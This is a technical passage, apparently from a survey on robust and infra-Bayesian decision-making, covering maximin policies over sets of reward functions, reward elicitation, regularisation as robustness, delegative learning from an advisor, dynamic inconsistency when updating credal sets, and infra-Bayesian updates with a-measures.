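A precise agent with an even prior is indifferent between A and B and prefers either to C. A maximin agent that cannot randomise picks C. If it can randomise, it tosses the fair coin, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. No choice can guarantee more, because none averages more than 0.5 over the two reward functions. Minimising the largest regret gives the same choices as maximin here, with or without randomisation.

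No single reward function could reproduce the "guaranteed" column. Under any one reward function, a coin toss between A and B is worth the average of A and B. A and B each guarantee 0, so the coin toss would also have to be worth 0, but it guarantees 0.5. Maximising the average reward function (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) doesn't ensure a positive guarantee either, since the agent may well choose A, which guarantees 0.

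The hedge works only if the reward function does not depend on the result of the coin toss. If the reward function could be r₂ whenever the coin selected A, the toss would guarantee 0 and C would be best again. This assumption seems easy to accept when the reward function represents a user's wishes, which rarely depend on the agent's coin. The plan is still odd, because an agent that recalculated after the coin selected A would find that A guarantees only 0 and switch to C.

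Maximin choice, unlike precise choice, also depends on where the zero of each candidate reward function is set. Halving all the rewards in the example and then adding 0.5 to r₂ gives r₁ = (0.5, 0, 0.2) and r₂ = (0.5, 1, 0.7). Each candidate still ranks the options, and lotteries over them, as before. The precise agent still picks A or B, and every regret is halved. But the maximin agent now picks A, which guarantees 0.5. Someone who builds a set of reward functions for a maximin agent therefore has to decide what counts as equally bad under different candidates, and behaviour or stated preferences may not settle that.

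### The general method for a known MDP

With many states and rounds, the agent can still compare policies by a list of numbers, one for each state and action. The *state-action frequency* f(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

f(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ P(sₙ = s, aₙ = a).

The expected utility of the policy is the inner product Σ f(s, a) r(s, a). A list of nonnegative numbers f is achievable exactly when the flow into each state matches the flow out of it:

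Σₐ f(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ f(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) for every s′,

where p₀ is the distribution of the starting state and the sum on the right runs over all s and a. Given such an f, the agent recovers a stationary policy by taking action a in state s with probability f(s, a) / Σ f(s, a′).

For finitely many candidates r₁ to r_K, the maximin policy solves a linear program. Maximise a number v subject to the flow equations and to

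v ≤ Σ f(s, a) r_k(s, a) for each k.

The three-option example has one state. Its constraints are v ≤ f(A) + 0.4 f(C) and v ≤ f(B) + 0.4 f(C), and the frequencies must add up to 1. The solution is f(A) = f(B) = 0.5. If linear inequalities describe the set of candidate reward functions, for example when each reward has an upper and a lower bound, duality again gives a linear program.

Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle than uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément points out that the set of reward functions needn't be rectangular, because expected utility is linear in the reward function r. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, because when an agent visits a state twice, that state's uncertain probabilities are multiplied together. The agent also gains nothing from remembering past states and actions, since every history-dependent policy has the same state-action frequencies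 as some stationary policy. Without rectangularity, however, the agent is no longer guaranteed a single policy that is best from every starting state.

All of this assumes that the agent does not see its rewards. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it never sees the reward, its best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which guarantees an expected discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.9. If it does see the reward, it can choose the first action at random, learn which action is better, and guarantee 9.5.

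Making the set convex removes this advantage. The convex set includes a reward function that gives 0.5 for both actions, under which there is nothing to learn and the total is 5 again. Adding weighted averages was harmless for beliefs about histories, because an average of two distributions describes a world in which one of them is true and the agent can find out which. An average of two reward functions, however, is a third reward function. A model of "r₁ or r₂" should therefore keep those two and mix only the probabilities.

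### Where sets of reward functions come from

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, list three sources of information about the reward function: bounds that a user or expert gives in advance, answers to questions, and observed behaviour. Their method asks questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". Each answer narrows the interval of possible values for r(s, a), and the agent can stop asking when the remaining uncertainty no longer matters.

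To decide when that is, they compute the policy whose largest regret over the remaining reward functions is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for each reward function. If the largest regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever candidate is true. Their algorithm keeps a short list of challengers, each a reward function with its best policy, and finds the policy with the least regret against the list. It then adds the challenger that gives this policy the most regret, and repeats. Finding that challenger takes so much computation that the exact method suits only small problems, though an approximation had an average error well under 10 percent.

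The algorithm queries rewards that have wide intervals and that either the current policy or its strongest challenger collects often. In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, it needed fewer than 100 queries on average to prove a policy optimal. The intervals still had 68 percent of their original total width at that point, so most of the uncertainty about r did not need to be resolved to identify an optimal policy. In a model of two servers that share computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 queries. Those queries covered 12 percent of the pairs, whereas a version that used maximin policies to choose its queries covered about 68 percent.

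The users in these experiments were simulated and always answered correctly. Regan and Boutilier warn that real people find it hard to put numbers on preferences and may confuse the reward of a state with the value of the states it leads to. A wrong answer would exclude the true reward function from the set, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Behaviour gives weaker information than direct answers. Suppose an observer watches someone in a known MDP and assumes that they act optimally. If f\* are the person's state-action frequencies, all the observer learns is that

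Σ f\*(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ Σ f(s, a) r(s, a) for every achievable f.

Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, so behaviour identifies the reward only partially. Multiplying r by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the agent's choices. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ does not change them either, for any function Φ on states. Once discounted, the added terms cancel along the path, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀) under every policy.

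A reward function that is 0 everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, since it makes every policy optimal. If it stays in the set, every policy has a guarantee of 0, and the maximin agent has no basis for choosing among them. Using regret instead avoids this particular problem, because every policy has zero regret under a constant reward.

Partial identification of the reward function does little harm while the agent stays in the same environment, because copying the person has no regret under any reward function in the set. It matters when the options change. If someone chose A over B and C, and A is no longer available, the agent can't tell from that choice whether they prefer B or C. With rewards between 0 and 1, choosing between B and C by a fair coin flip has a maximum expected regret of 0.5, and the agent can't lower that maximum without asking the person.

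### Robustness as regularisation

Many practical algorithms already hedge against wrong rewards by *regularising* the policy, which means that they subtract a penalty for choosing actions too predictably or add a bonus for randomness. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that, when the transitions are known, planning against a set of reward functions is the same as planning with one reward function and such a penalty.

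One case is short enough to derive. Suppose the estimated rewards in a state are r₀(a), and the true ones are r₀(a) + e(a), where the errors can be any numbers with Σ e(a)² ≤ α². Write ‖π‖ for the square root of Σ π(a)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ π(a) e(a) is never below −α‖π‖, and it equals −α‖π‖ when e(a) = −απ(a)/‖π‖. The worst expected reward is therefore

Σ π(a) r₀(a) − α‖π‖.

The penalty is largest for a deterministic policy, where ‖π‖ = 1, and smallest for a uniform one. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards 0.6 and 0.5, and α = 0.3. Always taking the better action guarantees an expected reward of 0.3, and choosing between the two with equal probability guarantees 0.338. The best policy takes the better action with probability 0.62 and guarantees 0.344. The worst errors against that policy reduce both actions' rewards to 0.344, so shifting probability toward either action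 would not increase the expected reward under those errors.

If the errors in different states are unconnected, the agent subtracts α‖π‖ in each state it visits and plans as usual, without searching for the worst case. Derman and colleagues extend this to uncertain transitions by adding a second penalty that grows with the size of the value function. On a five-by-five grid with both kinds of uncertainty, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with penalties and 54.8 seconds by searching for the worst model.

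The most common regulariser is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which algorithms add to the reward as a bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that the reward plus this bonus equals the worst case over a certain set of reward functions. The worst member of the set is r(a) − log π(a), which adds the most reward to the actions the agent takes least often. On their account the set depends on the policy, which makes it harder to say what the agent is protected against. With finitely many actions, the bonus is positive for any randomised policy, so the policy's "worst case" is better than its expected reward under r and, strangely, the set cannot contain r itself.

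Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove the oddity by measuring how far the policy departs from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and if π₀ is uniform it differs from an entropy bonus of strength λ only by a constant, so the best policy is the same. In a problem with one state, the corresponding set contains every reward function r − Δ with

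Σ π₀(a) e^(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

This set includes r, where Δ is 0, and grows with λ. With λ = 0.2 and the two actions worth 0.6 and 0.5, the best policy again takes the better action with probability 0.62, but its guarantee is 0.556 because this set is much smaller. Nature can lower one reward by at most 0.139, and only if it raises the other.

Whether regularisation helps in practice depends on how well the set of reward functions matches the mistakes that occur. Eysenbach and Levine scored agents on four simulated control tasks by the worst reward function in their set, and only entropy-regularised training did well, as the theorem suggests. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) provides a more independent check by training agents on deliberately altered rewards and testing them on the true ones. For a simulated running robot, adding an entropy bonus improved performance, but performance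 fell again when the bonus was too strong.

### Rewards the agent cannot observe

An agent may care about things it never sees. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result. A precise agent can replace the hidden reward after each history with its expected value given that history, without changing the expected utility of any policy.

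The replacement does change regret, however, because regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true universe. After the replacement, that person would still know how the observations behave but would have to compute rewards as if they didn't know which universe was real. An agent could therefore have a good regret bound in the new problem and still have a large loss in the original one.

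Some of these problems are unlearnable even without traps. Suppose the agent always observes the same thing, and either action a gives reward 1 and action b gives 0 in every round, or the reverse. The agent can't get any evidence about which hypothesis is true. Its regrets under the two hypotheses, measured against the best policy for each, always add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5 however patient the agent is. A maximin agent would toss a coin every round to guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 per round, but it still wouldn't learn which hypothesis is true.

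Kosoy addresses this by letting rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. An *instrumental state* gives the probability of every future observation for every course of action. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. The function must be continuous, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two.

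Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to a more concrete one. A reward function is instrumental if and only if there is an experiment that ends with probability 1, and a bounded score for its possible results, such that the expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

The experiment may reduce the agent's reward or cause damage. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening the shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery ruin it. The agent can look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to make any paperclips.

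The associated regret bound covers agents that observe which state they are in but not the state's reward. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by colour but may not know which metal is heavier until it weighs one. The bound assumes that there are no traps and that the experiments have a bounded expected length. It does not cover an agent that might have to sacrifice itself, such as a robot bodyguard. If every observation after the agent's death is the same, all possible futures without it count as the same instrumental state and have the same reward, whether or not the person it was guarding survived.

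### Learning the reward from an advisor

People who cannot write down a reward function can often still act on it. Kosoy describes two models, the earlier of which is called delegative inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent either acts itself or lets an advisor act. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function. The agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next, but no rewards.

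As before, γ = e^(−1/t), where t is the agent's horizon. V is the best utility achievable from the current history, and Q(a) is the best achievable after taking action a first. The advisor has rationality β if its probability of choosing a is at most e^(−β(V − Q(a))) times that of its most likely action. Kosoy proves that a countable class of universes with such advisors is learnable if β(t)/t^(2/3) grows without limit as t does.

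This allows the advisor to be careless about small losses as long as it is extremely careful about permanent ones. Wasting one round loses about 1/t of the total utility. If t is a million, then t^(2/3) is 10,000, and an advisor with β = 20,000 may choose an action that wastes the round e^(−0.02), or 98 percent, as often as the best action. But the probability that it falls into a trap that destroys all future reward is at most e^(−20,000).

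Suppose an agent has three actions but doesn't know which one gives a reward of 1, which gives 0, and which is a trap. The advisor above takes the action with reward 1 about 50.5 percent of the time and the action with reward 0 about 49.5 percent. If the agent delegates for the first 100,000 rounds and then repeats the advisor's most frequent action, it picks the right action with probability above 99.9 percent and loses about 5 percent of the total utility, compared with about half if it delegates forever.

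The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent acts alone whenever some action has an expected loss below a threshold τ, and delegates otherwise. Acting alone leads to a loss of about tτ over t rounds. When the agent delegates, no action has an expected loss below τ under its current beliefs, and the advisor's choice probabilities differ between the remaining hypotheses by roughly βτ. Detecting such a difference takes about 1/(βτ)² observations. Each delegation adds a loss of about 1/β, since the advisor rarely makes larger mistakes, so the total loss from delegation is about 1/(β³τ²). The two losses are equal when τ = 1/(βt^(1/3)), and each is then t^(2/3)/β. Both losses vanish for a patient agent exactly when β grows faster than t^(2/3).

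Kosoy acknowledges that assuming the advisor knows the environment is unrealistic. If the advisor has only probabilistic beliefs about the environment, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, a patient agent does nearly as well as the policy that is best given the advisor's beliefs.

Kosoy's later model requires less of the advisor, but all its hypotheses share one reward function, so the reward is no longer uncertain. The agent also sees its rewards. The advisor only has to take a nearly optimal action with at least some minimum probability and avoid actions that lose value in the long run. For a finite set of universes that behave like finite MDPs, regret against the best policy for the true universe is then at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long.

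In the proof, the agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new hypothesis every T rounds. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below δ, and it delegates when no action is safe under all the remaining hypotheses. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis adds about δ to the agent's loss, changing plans every T rounds adds about 1/T, and following wrong hypotheses adds about √(T(1 − γ)/δ). Setting δ = (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T = 1/δ makes all three terms equal to (1 − γ)^(1/4).

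Both delegation results use ordinary priors over a list of universes and assume that the true universe is on the list. Neither uses credal sets or maximin choice.

### When the environment and the reward are linked

So far the uncertainty has mostly been about r alone. In general an agent has a set of pairs (μ, r), and some environments may occur only with some reward functions. Suppose the gambler always uses the original lever machine and the owner always uses its mirror image. For a single pull, the right lever is worth 0.8 to the gambler and 0.5 to the owner, and the left lever is worth 0.5 to the gambler and 0.2 to the owner. The right lever is better for both and is worth at least 0.5.

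If the agent ignored the link and allowed either employer to have either machine, the right lever would guarantee only 0.2, because the owner might have the original machine. Its best option would be to toss a coin between the levers, which would guarantee 0.35.

Links also make the reduction to an average reward function invalid. If the two linked pairs are equally likely, the right lever is worth (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 on average and the left one 0.35. The average reward function gives 0.5 for a coin and 0.5 for nothing, which makes the levers look equally good. The precise agent has to average the rewards separately after each history, using the probabilities given that history. A coin from the right lever makes the gambler more likely, so it is worth 0.62 rather than 0.5. In repeated play, an agent can learn whom it works for by watching how often the machine pays, without ever seeing a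 reward.

A convex set of pairs of transition probabilities and rewards can produce a set of transitions and expected rewards that is not convex, and the usual minimax argument for stationary policies then no longer applies. Grand-Clément considers an action that leads to a new state with probability q and gives a reward of q if it gets there. The expected reward is q², which is 0 for the pair with q = 0 and 1 for the pair with q = 1. The pair halfway between them has an expected reward of 0.25, while an even chance of facing one or the other has an expected reward of 0.5.

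If that second set is convex, closed and s-rectangular, the recursion for robust MDPs still works, but nature now picks a reward and a next-state distribution together. A finite list of complete MDPs is usually not rectangular, because learning the rewards or transitions in one state can reveal them in all the others. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses such lists, in which each MDP may have its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. It evaluates a policy by its largest regret against the best policy for each MDP on the list.

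## How should the agent update a set of distributions?

In the sections on planning, the agent mostly chose its whole policy before the first round. A precise agent behaves the same way if it instead conditions its distribution on each observation and chooses the best action from there. The obvious counterpart for a credal set, which philosophers call *generalised conditioning*, is to condition every distribution in the set, dropping any that gave the observation probability 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule as the standard assumption. An agent that combines it with the maximin rule can abandon its own plan.

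### A plan that does not survive

Suppose somebody draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn (30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones) and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or on black, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent receives a fixed payment y. Let y be 1 for now. The probability of black, q, lies between 0 and 2/3.

Before the draw, the plan "bet on black if not yellow" amounts to the earlier bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3. The plan "bet on red if not yellow" amounts to the bet on "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

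It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Conditioning turns the probability of red into (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees 0, and the agent switches to red. An agent that always does this is following the policy that guarantees 1/3, although 2/3 was available and nothing unforeseen has happened. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, meaning that the agent's later preferences overturn the plan that its earlier preferences selected. (Randomising doesn't cure it. After the observation, the agent would toss a fair coin between red and black, and a plan to do that guarantees 1/2 from the start.)

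The switch happens because conditioning discards the yellow branch. If the urn has no black balls, a bet on black cannot win once yellow is ruled out, but yellow had probability 2/3 in that same urn and would have given the agent a reward of 1. The agent took that possible reward into account when choosing its original plan, but the conditioned set no longer includes it.

With y = 0, the agent plans to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while black guarantees 0, and conditioning preserves this plan. But once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the problems with y = 0 and y = 1 are identical. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use this to show that the difficulty extends well beyond conditioning. Any rule that depends only on the set and the observation must rank the two bets the same way in both problems, so it is consistent with both plans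 only if it makes the agent indifferent between the bets.

They rule out that escape by adding a third option. In this urn, it could be a hedge that pays 0.6 whether the ball is red or black. From the start, the hedge guarantees 0.2 when y = 0 and 0.6 when y = 1, so the two plans remain best. To carry them out, the agent would need a lower probability of at least 0.6 for red in one problem and at least 0.6 for black in the other, and no single set provides both.

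### Dilation

Conditioning can also make a belief less precise no matter what the agent observes. This is called *dilation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Roger White. Somebody takes a statement X that the agent knows little about. They write whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They then paint over the coin's own markings and toss it.

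Suppose the agent's probabilities for X range from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the agent looks at the coin, heads has a probability of exactly 1/2. If "X" lands uppermost, the coin shows heads exactly when X is true, so a distribution that gave X probability x now gives heads probability x. If "not X" lands uppermost, the same distribution gives heads probability 1 − x. Either way, the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

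The agent now chooses between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a certain 0.4. Before looking, it prefers the bet, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Whatever it sees when it looks, that guarantee falls to 0.1, so it takes the 0.4. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 to avoid looking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for a precise agent.

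White objects that if an agent knows what it will believe about heads tomorrow, it should already believe that today. Defenders of credal sets reply that the two possible later beliefs differ, even though they cover the same range of probabilities. For example, a distribution with x = 0.9 gives heads probability 0.9 after "X" and 0.1 after "not X", so no distribution makes heads unlikely in both cases. This reply reasonably defends the belief, but it doesn't help a maximin agent that conditions on what it observes. The agent uses x = 0.1 as its worst case after "X" and x = 0.9 after "not X", but x can't have both values.

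### Discarding some of the distributions

An alternative rule, *maximum-likelihood updating*, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. In the urn, this leaves only q = 2/3, so black has probability 2/3 and the agent bets on black. That bet follows the plan for y = 1 but not for y = 0, the case where generalised conditioning succeeded.

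Philosophers have another reason to discard distributions. An agent that uses generalised conditioning sometimes learns nothing from evidence, a problem called belief inertia. If its set contains every degree of bias for a coin, including certainty of heads and certainty of tails, then its probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, examine a proposed remedy named Alpha Cut, which drops every distribution whose prior probability for the evidence is below α times the highest in the set. Setting α = 1 keeps only the maximum-likelihood distributions, and lower values are more lenient.

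Alpha Cut does learn, but rather erratically. With α = 0.75 and the same all-inclusive set, a single head raises the lower probability of heads from 0 to 0.75, which excludes a fair coin. Another 199 heads do not raise it further. The rule can also produce a sure loss, because it discards different distributions when the agent considers heads than when it considers tails. In one example, after three heads and one tail, the agent pays 0.60 each for a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, which together return 1.

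Peden and colleagues also simulated bettors who saw four more tosses before each of 1,000 bets. A precise bettor with a flat prior did best overall. Bettors using generalised conditioning and Alpha Cut performed similarly to each other, but both fell behind the precise bettor when the coin was strongly biased. For example, after eight heads in nine tosses, the flat prior gives heads a probability of 0.82, while the probabilities in the conditioned set range from 0.08 to 0.98. If a ticket on heads costs 0.70, the precise bettor buys it and the bettor with the set bets on tails.

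The comparison is a fair warning about very wide sets, but it provides little evidence about maximin agents. The imprecise bettors weighted the best case three times as heavily as the worst, and the tosses were independent, as the precise bettor assumed. Peden and colleagues conclude that anyone inclined to use Alpha Cut should prefer Calibration, which turns information about physical probabilities into an interval for each belief. In one version, the agent then adopts the least committal distribution that fits the intervals.

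*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes a more general rule, under which an agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up the others. Generalised conditioning and maximum likelihood are special cases. An agent using the rule can learn when starting from complete ignorance and can update on events that had probability 0.

### Making the set rectangular

One can restrict the sets instead of changing the rule. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) splits each distribution into the probabilities of what the agent will learn next and the conditional probabilities after each thing it might learn. A set is *rectangular* if combining the first part of any member with the conditional parts of any others always gives a distribution in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some standard conditions, an agent that follows the maximin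 rule after every history is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions each distribution. The recursion for robust MDPs relied on a similar property, so conditioning does not cause dynamic inconsistency there.

Ellsberg's set is not rectangular. "Not yellow" is certain when q = 2/3, and red is certain given "not yellow" when q = 0. A rectangular set must also contain the distribution that combines these two probabilities, under which the ball is certainly red, even though only a third of the balls are red. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set and y = 1, the plan to bet on black guarantees 0 and the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so, which makes it consistent, but only because it adopted the worse plan from the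 start.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that this reverses the usual choice in Ellsberg's problem. In their view, the enlarged set represents the agent's preferences, including its habit of reasoning backwards from later choices, and need not be the set of probabilities the agent considers possible. They argue that rectangular sets are natural when the ignorance arises anew at each step, as in a random walk whose probability of going up can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 each time, whatever happened before.

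Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's original set is rectangular and the enlarged one isn't. That is awkward for a reinforcement learner, whose actions may determine what it learns first.

### Keeping to the plan

The agent could also compute its maximin policy at the start and follow it without ever updating. In the urn example, it would then bet on black. This is consistent for any credal set, but the agent has to decide in advance what to do after every possible history. With ten possible observations per round, there are 10²⁰ sequences of observations after 20 rounds. The agent also needs a reason to stick to the policy, since it would prefer red if it conditioned its beliefs.

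Hanany and Klibanoff's rules condition only some of the distributions, chosen so that the planned action stays optimal. For the urn without the hedge, the agent could keep the distributions with q ≥ 1/3 when y = 1 and those with q ≤ 1/3 when y = 0. The updated belief therefore depends on the agent's plan and the options it had, as their argument about the hedge requires.

Peden and colleagues point out that an imprecise agent that judges each choice as part of a sequence has to remember its earlier choices, whereas a precise Bayesian can forget them all and still avoid a sure loss.

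### Keeping the value of the other branches

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) describes a way to compare two acts after an event. The agent can set both acts equal to the same act g in every state the event rules out, then apply its original preferences. Infra-Bayesianism turns this method into an operation on the agent's beliefs.

An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is an offset. It gives a utility function f the value λμ(f) + b, where μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ. An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1 and b = 0. The agent's belief is a set of a-measures, and E(f) is the lowest value that any of them gives to f.

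Let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the utility of the histories ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* states the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1−L)g)).

The first part deletes the histories that did not happen, without scaling up the rest. adamShimi points out that conditioning each distribution separately loses the information about which one predicted the observation better. Here, the total weight of λμL preserves that information. The second part takes the expected utility that μ assigned to the deleted histories and adds it to the offset.

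To see that the plan always survives, add up the value of f after the update:

λμ(Lf) + λμ((1−L)g) + b.

This is the value the original a-measure gave to the plan that yields f if the observation occurs and g otherwise. The agent therefore ranks its options after the observation as it ranked the corresponding plans before it.

The agent then *renormalises*. It computes E(0) and E(1), the lowest values of the constant functions 0 and 1 after the update. It subtracts E(0) from every offset, then divides both parts of every a-measure by E(1) − E(0). This restores E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 without changing any rankings. Renormalisation fails if E(0) = E(1), meaning the guaranteed utility is the same whatever happens from now on. Bayesian updating likewise fails on an observation of probability 0.

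In the urn, each distribution starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. After "not yellow", it has weight 1/3 on red, weight q on black, and an offset of (2/3 − q)y. For y = 1, a bet on black is worth q + 2/3 − q = 2/3 under every a-measure in the set. A bet on red is worth 1 − q, which is 1/3 at worst. The agent bets on black, as planned. The table gives the results for other payments:

| Payment on yellow (y) | Red: guarantee | Black: guarantee | Red: renormalised | Black: renormalised |
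|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The offset matters even when every hypothesis gives the observation the same probability. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa), describes an agent that sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

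The best deterministic policy is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. If the coin lands heads, conditioning leaves the agent unsure which environment it is in, because heads had probability 1/2 in both, and either answer now guarantees 0. But the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. If the agent includes these values as offsets, "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" has the better worst case, so the agent says it, as planned.

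If the agent would instead have said "heads" after tails, the offset for the first environment would be 0, and saying "heads" would now be better. So g has to include the agent's own behaviour on the branches that did not occur. adamShimi notes that the update lets an agent make its decisions one at a time and still agree with the best advance plan, but doesn't solve the problem of computing the utility of those other branches.

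### Belief and value no longer separate

A precise agent's posterior depends on its prior and the evidence, but not on what it wants. The urn table shows that this is not true for an agent that updates a set of distributions. With the same initial set and the same observation, an agent with y = 0 acts as if the ball were certainly red, and one with y = 1 acts as if it were black with probability 2/3.

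Which urn is worst for a bet depends on what yellow pays. If yellow pays nothing, the worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls, but if yellow pays 1, having fewer black balls does no harm because a yellow ball replaces each missing black one.

This departs considerably from Bayes' rule. One cannot pass the updated belief to an agent with a different reward function. An agent unsure of its reward function has to include the possible reward functions in what its distributions describe, since otherwise it has no definite g to use. The update's dependence on the reward function is hard to avoid if the agent is still to prefer its original plan after updating. Hanany and Klibanoff reached a similar result while keeping ordinary credal sets. According to Wang (2003), Epstein and Le Breton proved that if one keeps all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and adds dynamic consistency,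 the update must be Bayesian.

### Infradistributions

After an update, the agent's belief is generally no longer a credal set, so it is represented by an *infradistribution*, a nonempty, closed, convex set of a-measures with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 that meets some technical conditions. Different sets can give the same value E(f) for every f, so the definition also requires the set to include every a-measure that can be added without lowering E(f) for any f. Each E then corresponds to exactly one set.

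The other description replaces the set with the function E, which assigns a value to every continuous utility function f between 0 and 1. E is continuous, never decreases when f increases, and is *concave*. Concavity means that the value of a mixture of two utility functions is at least the same mixture of their values, which is the hedging effect from Ellsberg's urn. The a-measures in the set correspond to exactly the planes that never go below the graph of E. Each description can therefore be recovered from the other, which is called Legendre–Fenchel duality.

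If E is linear, the infradistribution is a single probability distribution. If E is concave and also satisfies E(cf + d) = cE(f) + d for nonnegative constants c and d that keep the utilities between 0 and 1, it is a credal set. The urn with y = 0.5 requires the general case. After "not yellow", the value of f is

E(f) = ½ f(red) + min(f(black), ½).

A bet that pays 1 on black and a bet that pays 1/2 on black are both worth 1/2. Under a credal set, halving a bet always halves its lower expectation, so no credal set gives both values. The value stops rising once black pays more than yellow, because the worst-case urn then has no black balls and a larger prize for black makes no difference.

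Wang reports a related theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler about agents that maximise a Choquet integral. If the updated agent must also maximise one, g has to assign the ruled-out event either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. These two choices correspond to the rows for y = 1 and y = 0, where the updated belief happens to be a single distribution. Infra-Bayesianism can allow any g because it doesn't require the updated belief to be a credal set or to come from a Choquet integral.

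If the agent starts with a single distribution μ, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The deleted branches then add the same constant, μ((1−L)g), to the value of every option. Renormalisation subtracts this constant and divides by μ(L), which leaves the ordinary conditional expectation, μ(Lf)/μ(L), with no dependence on g. More generally, if all the distributions in a credal set agree on the probability of the observation and on the expected utility of the deleted branches, the update is the same as conditioning each distribution separately. Generalised conditioning would therefore be safe in the urn example if the agent knew the number of yellow balls.

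Updating on two observations in turn, with the same g, gives the same result as updating on both at once, so unlike with rectangular sets, the order does not matter. The update also maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. A program therefore needs to store and update only the corners of the set.

An agent can also treat several infradistributions as hypotheses and assign each a prior probability. After an observation, it updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies the weight of hypothesis i by Eᵢ(1) − Eᵢ(0), computed before renormalising. For a precise hypothesis, this factor is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. In general, it measures how much the agent's guarantee under hypothesis i still depends on what happens next. If the guarantee no longer depends on what happens next, the hypothesis gets weight 0.

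Suppose the agent gives even odds to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour, and it learns that the ball is not yellow. If y is the payoff on yellow, the update multiplies the probability of the known urn by 2/3 and that of Ellsberg's urn by (1 + 2y)/3, then rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of Ellsberg's urn falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if y = 0, but rises to 3/5 if y = 1.

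## What can the agent learn, and how fast?

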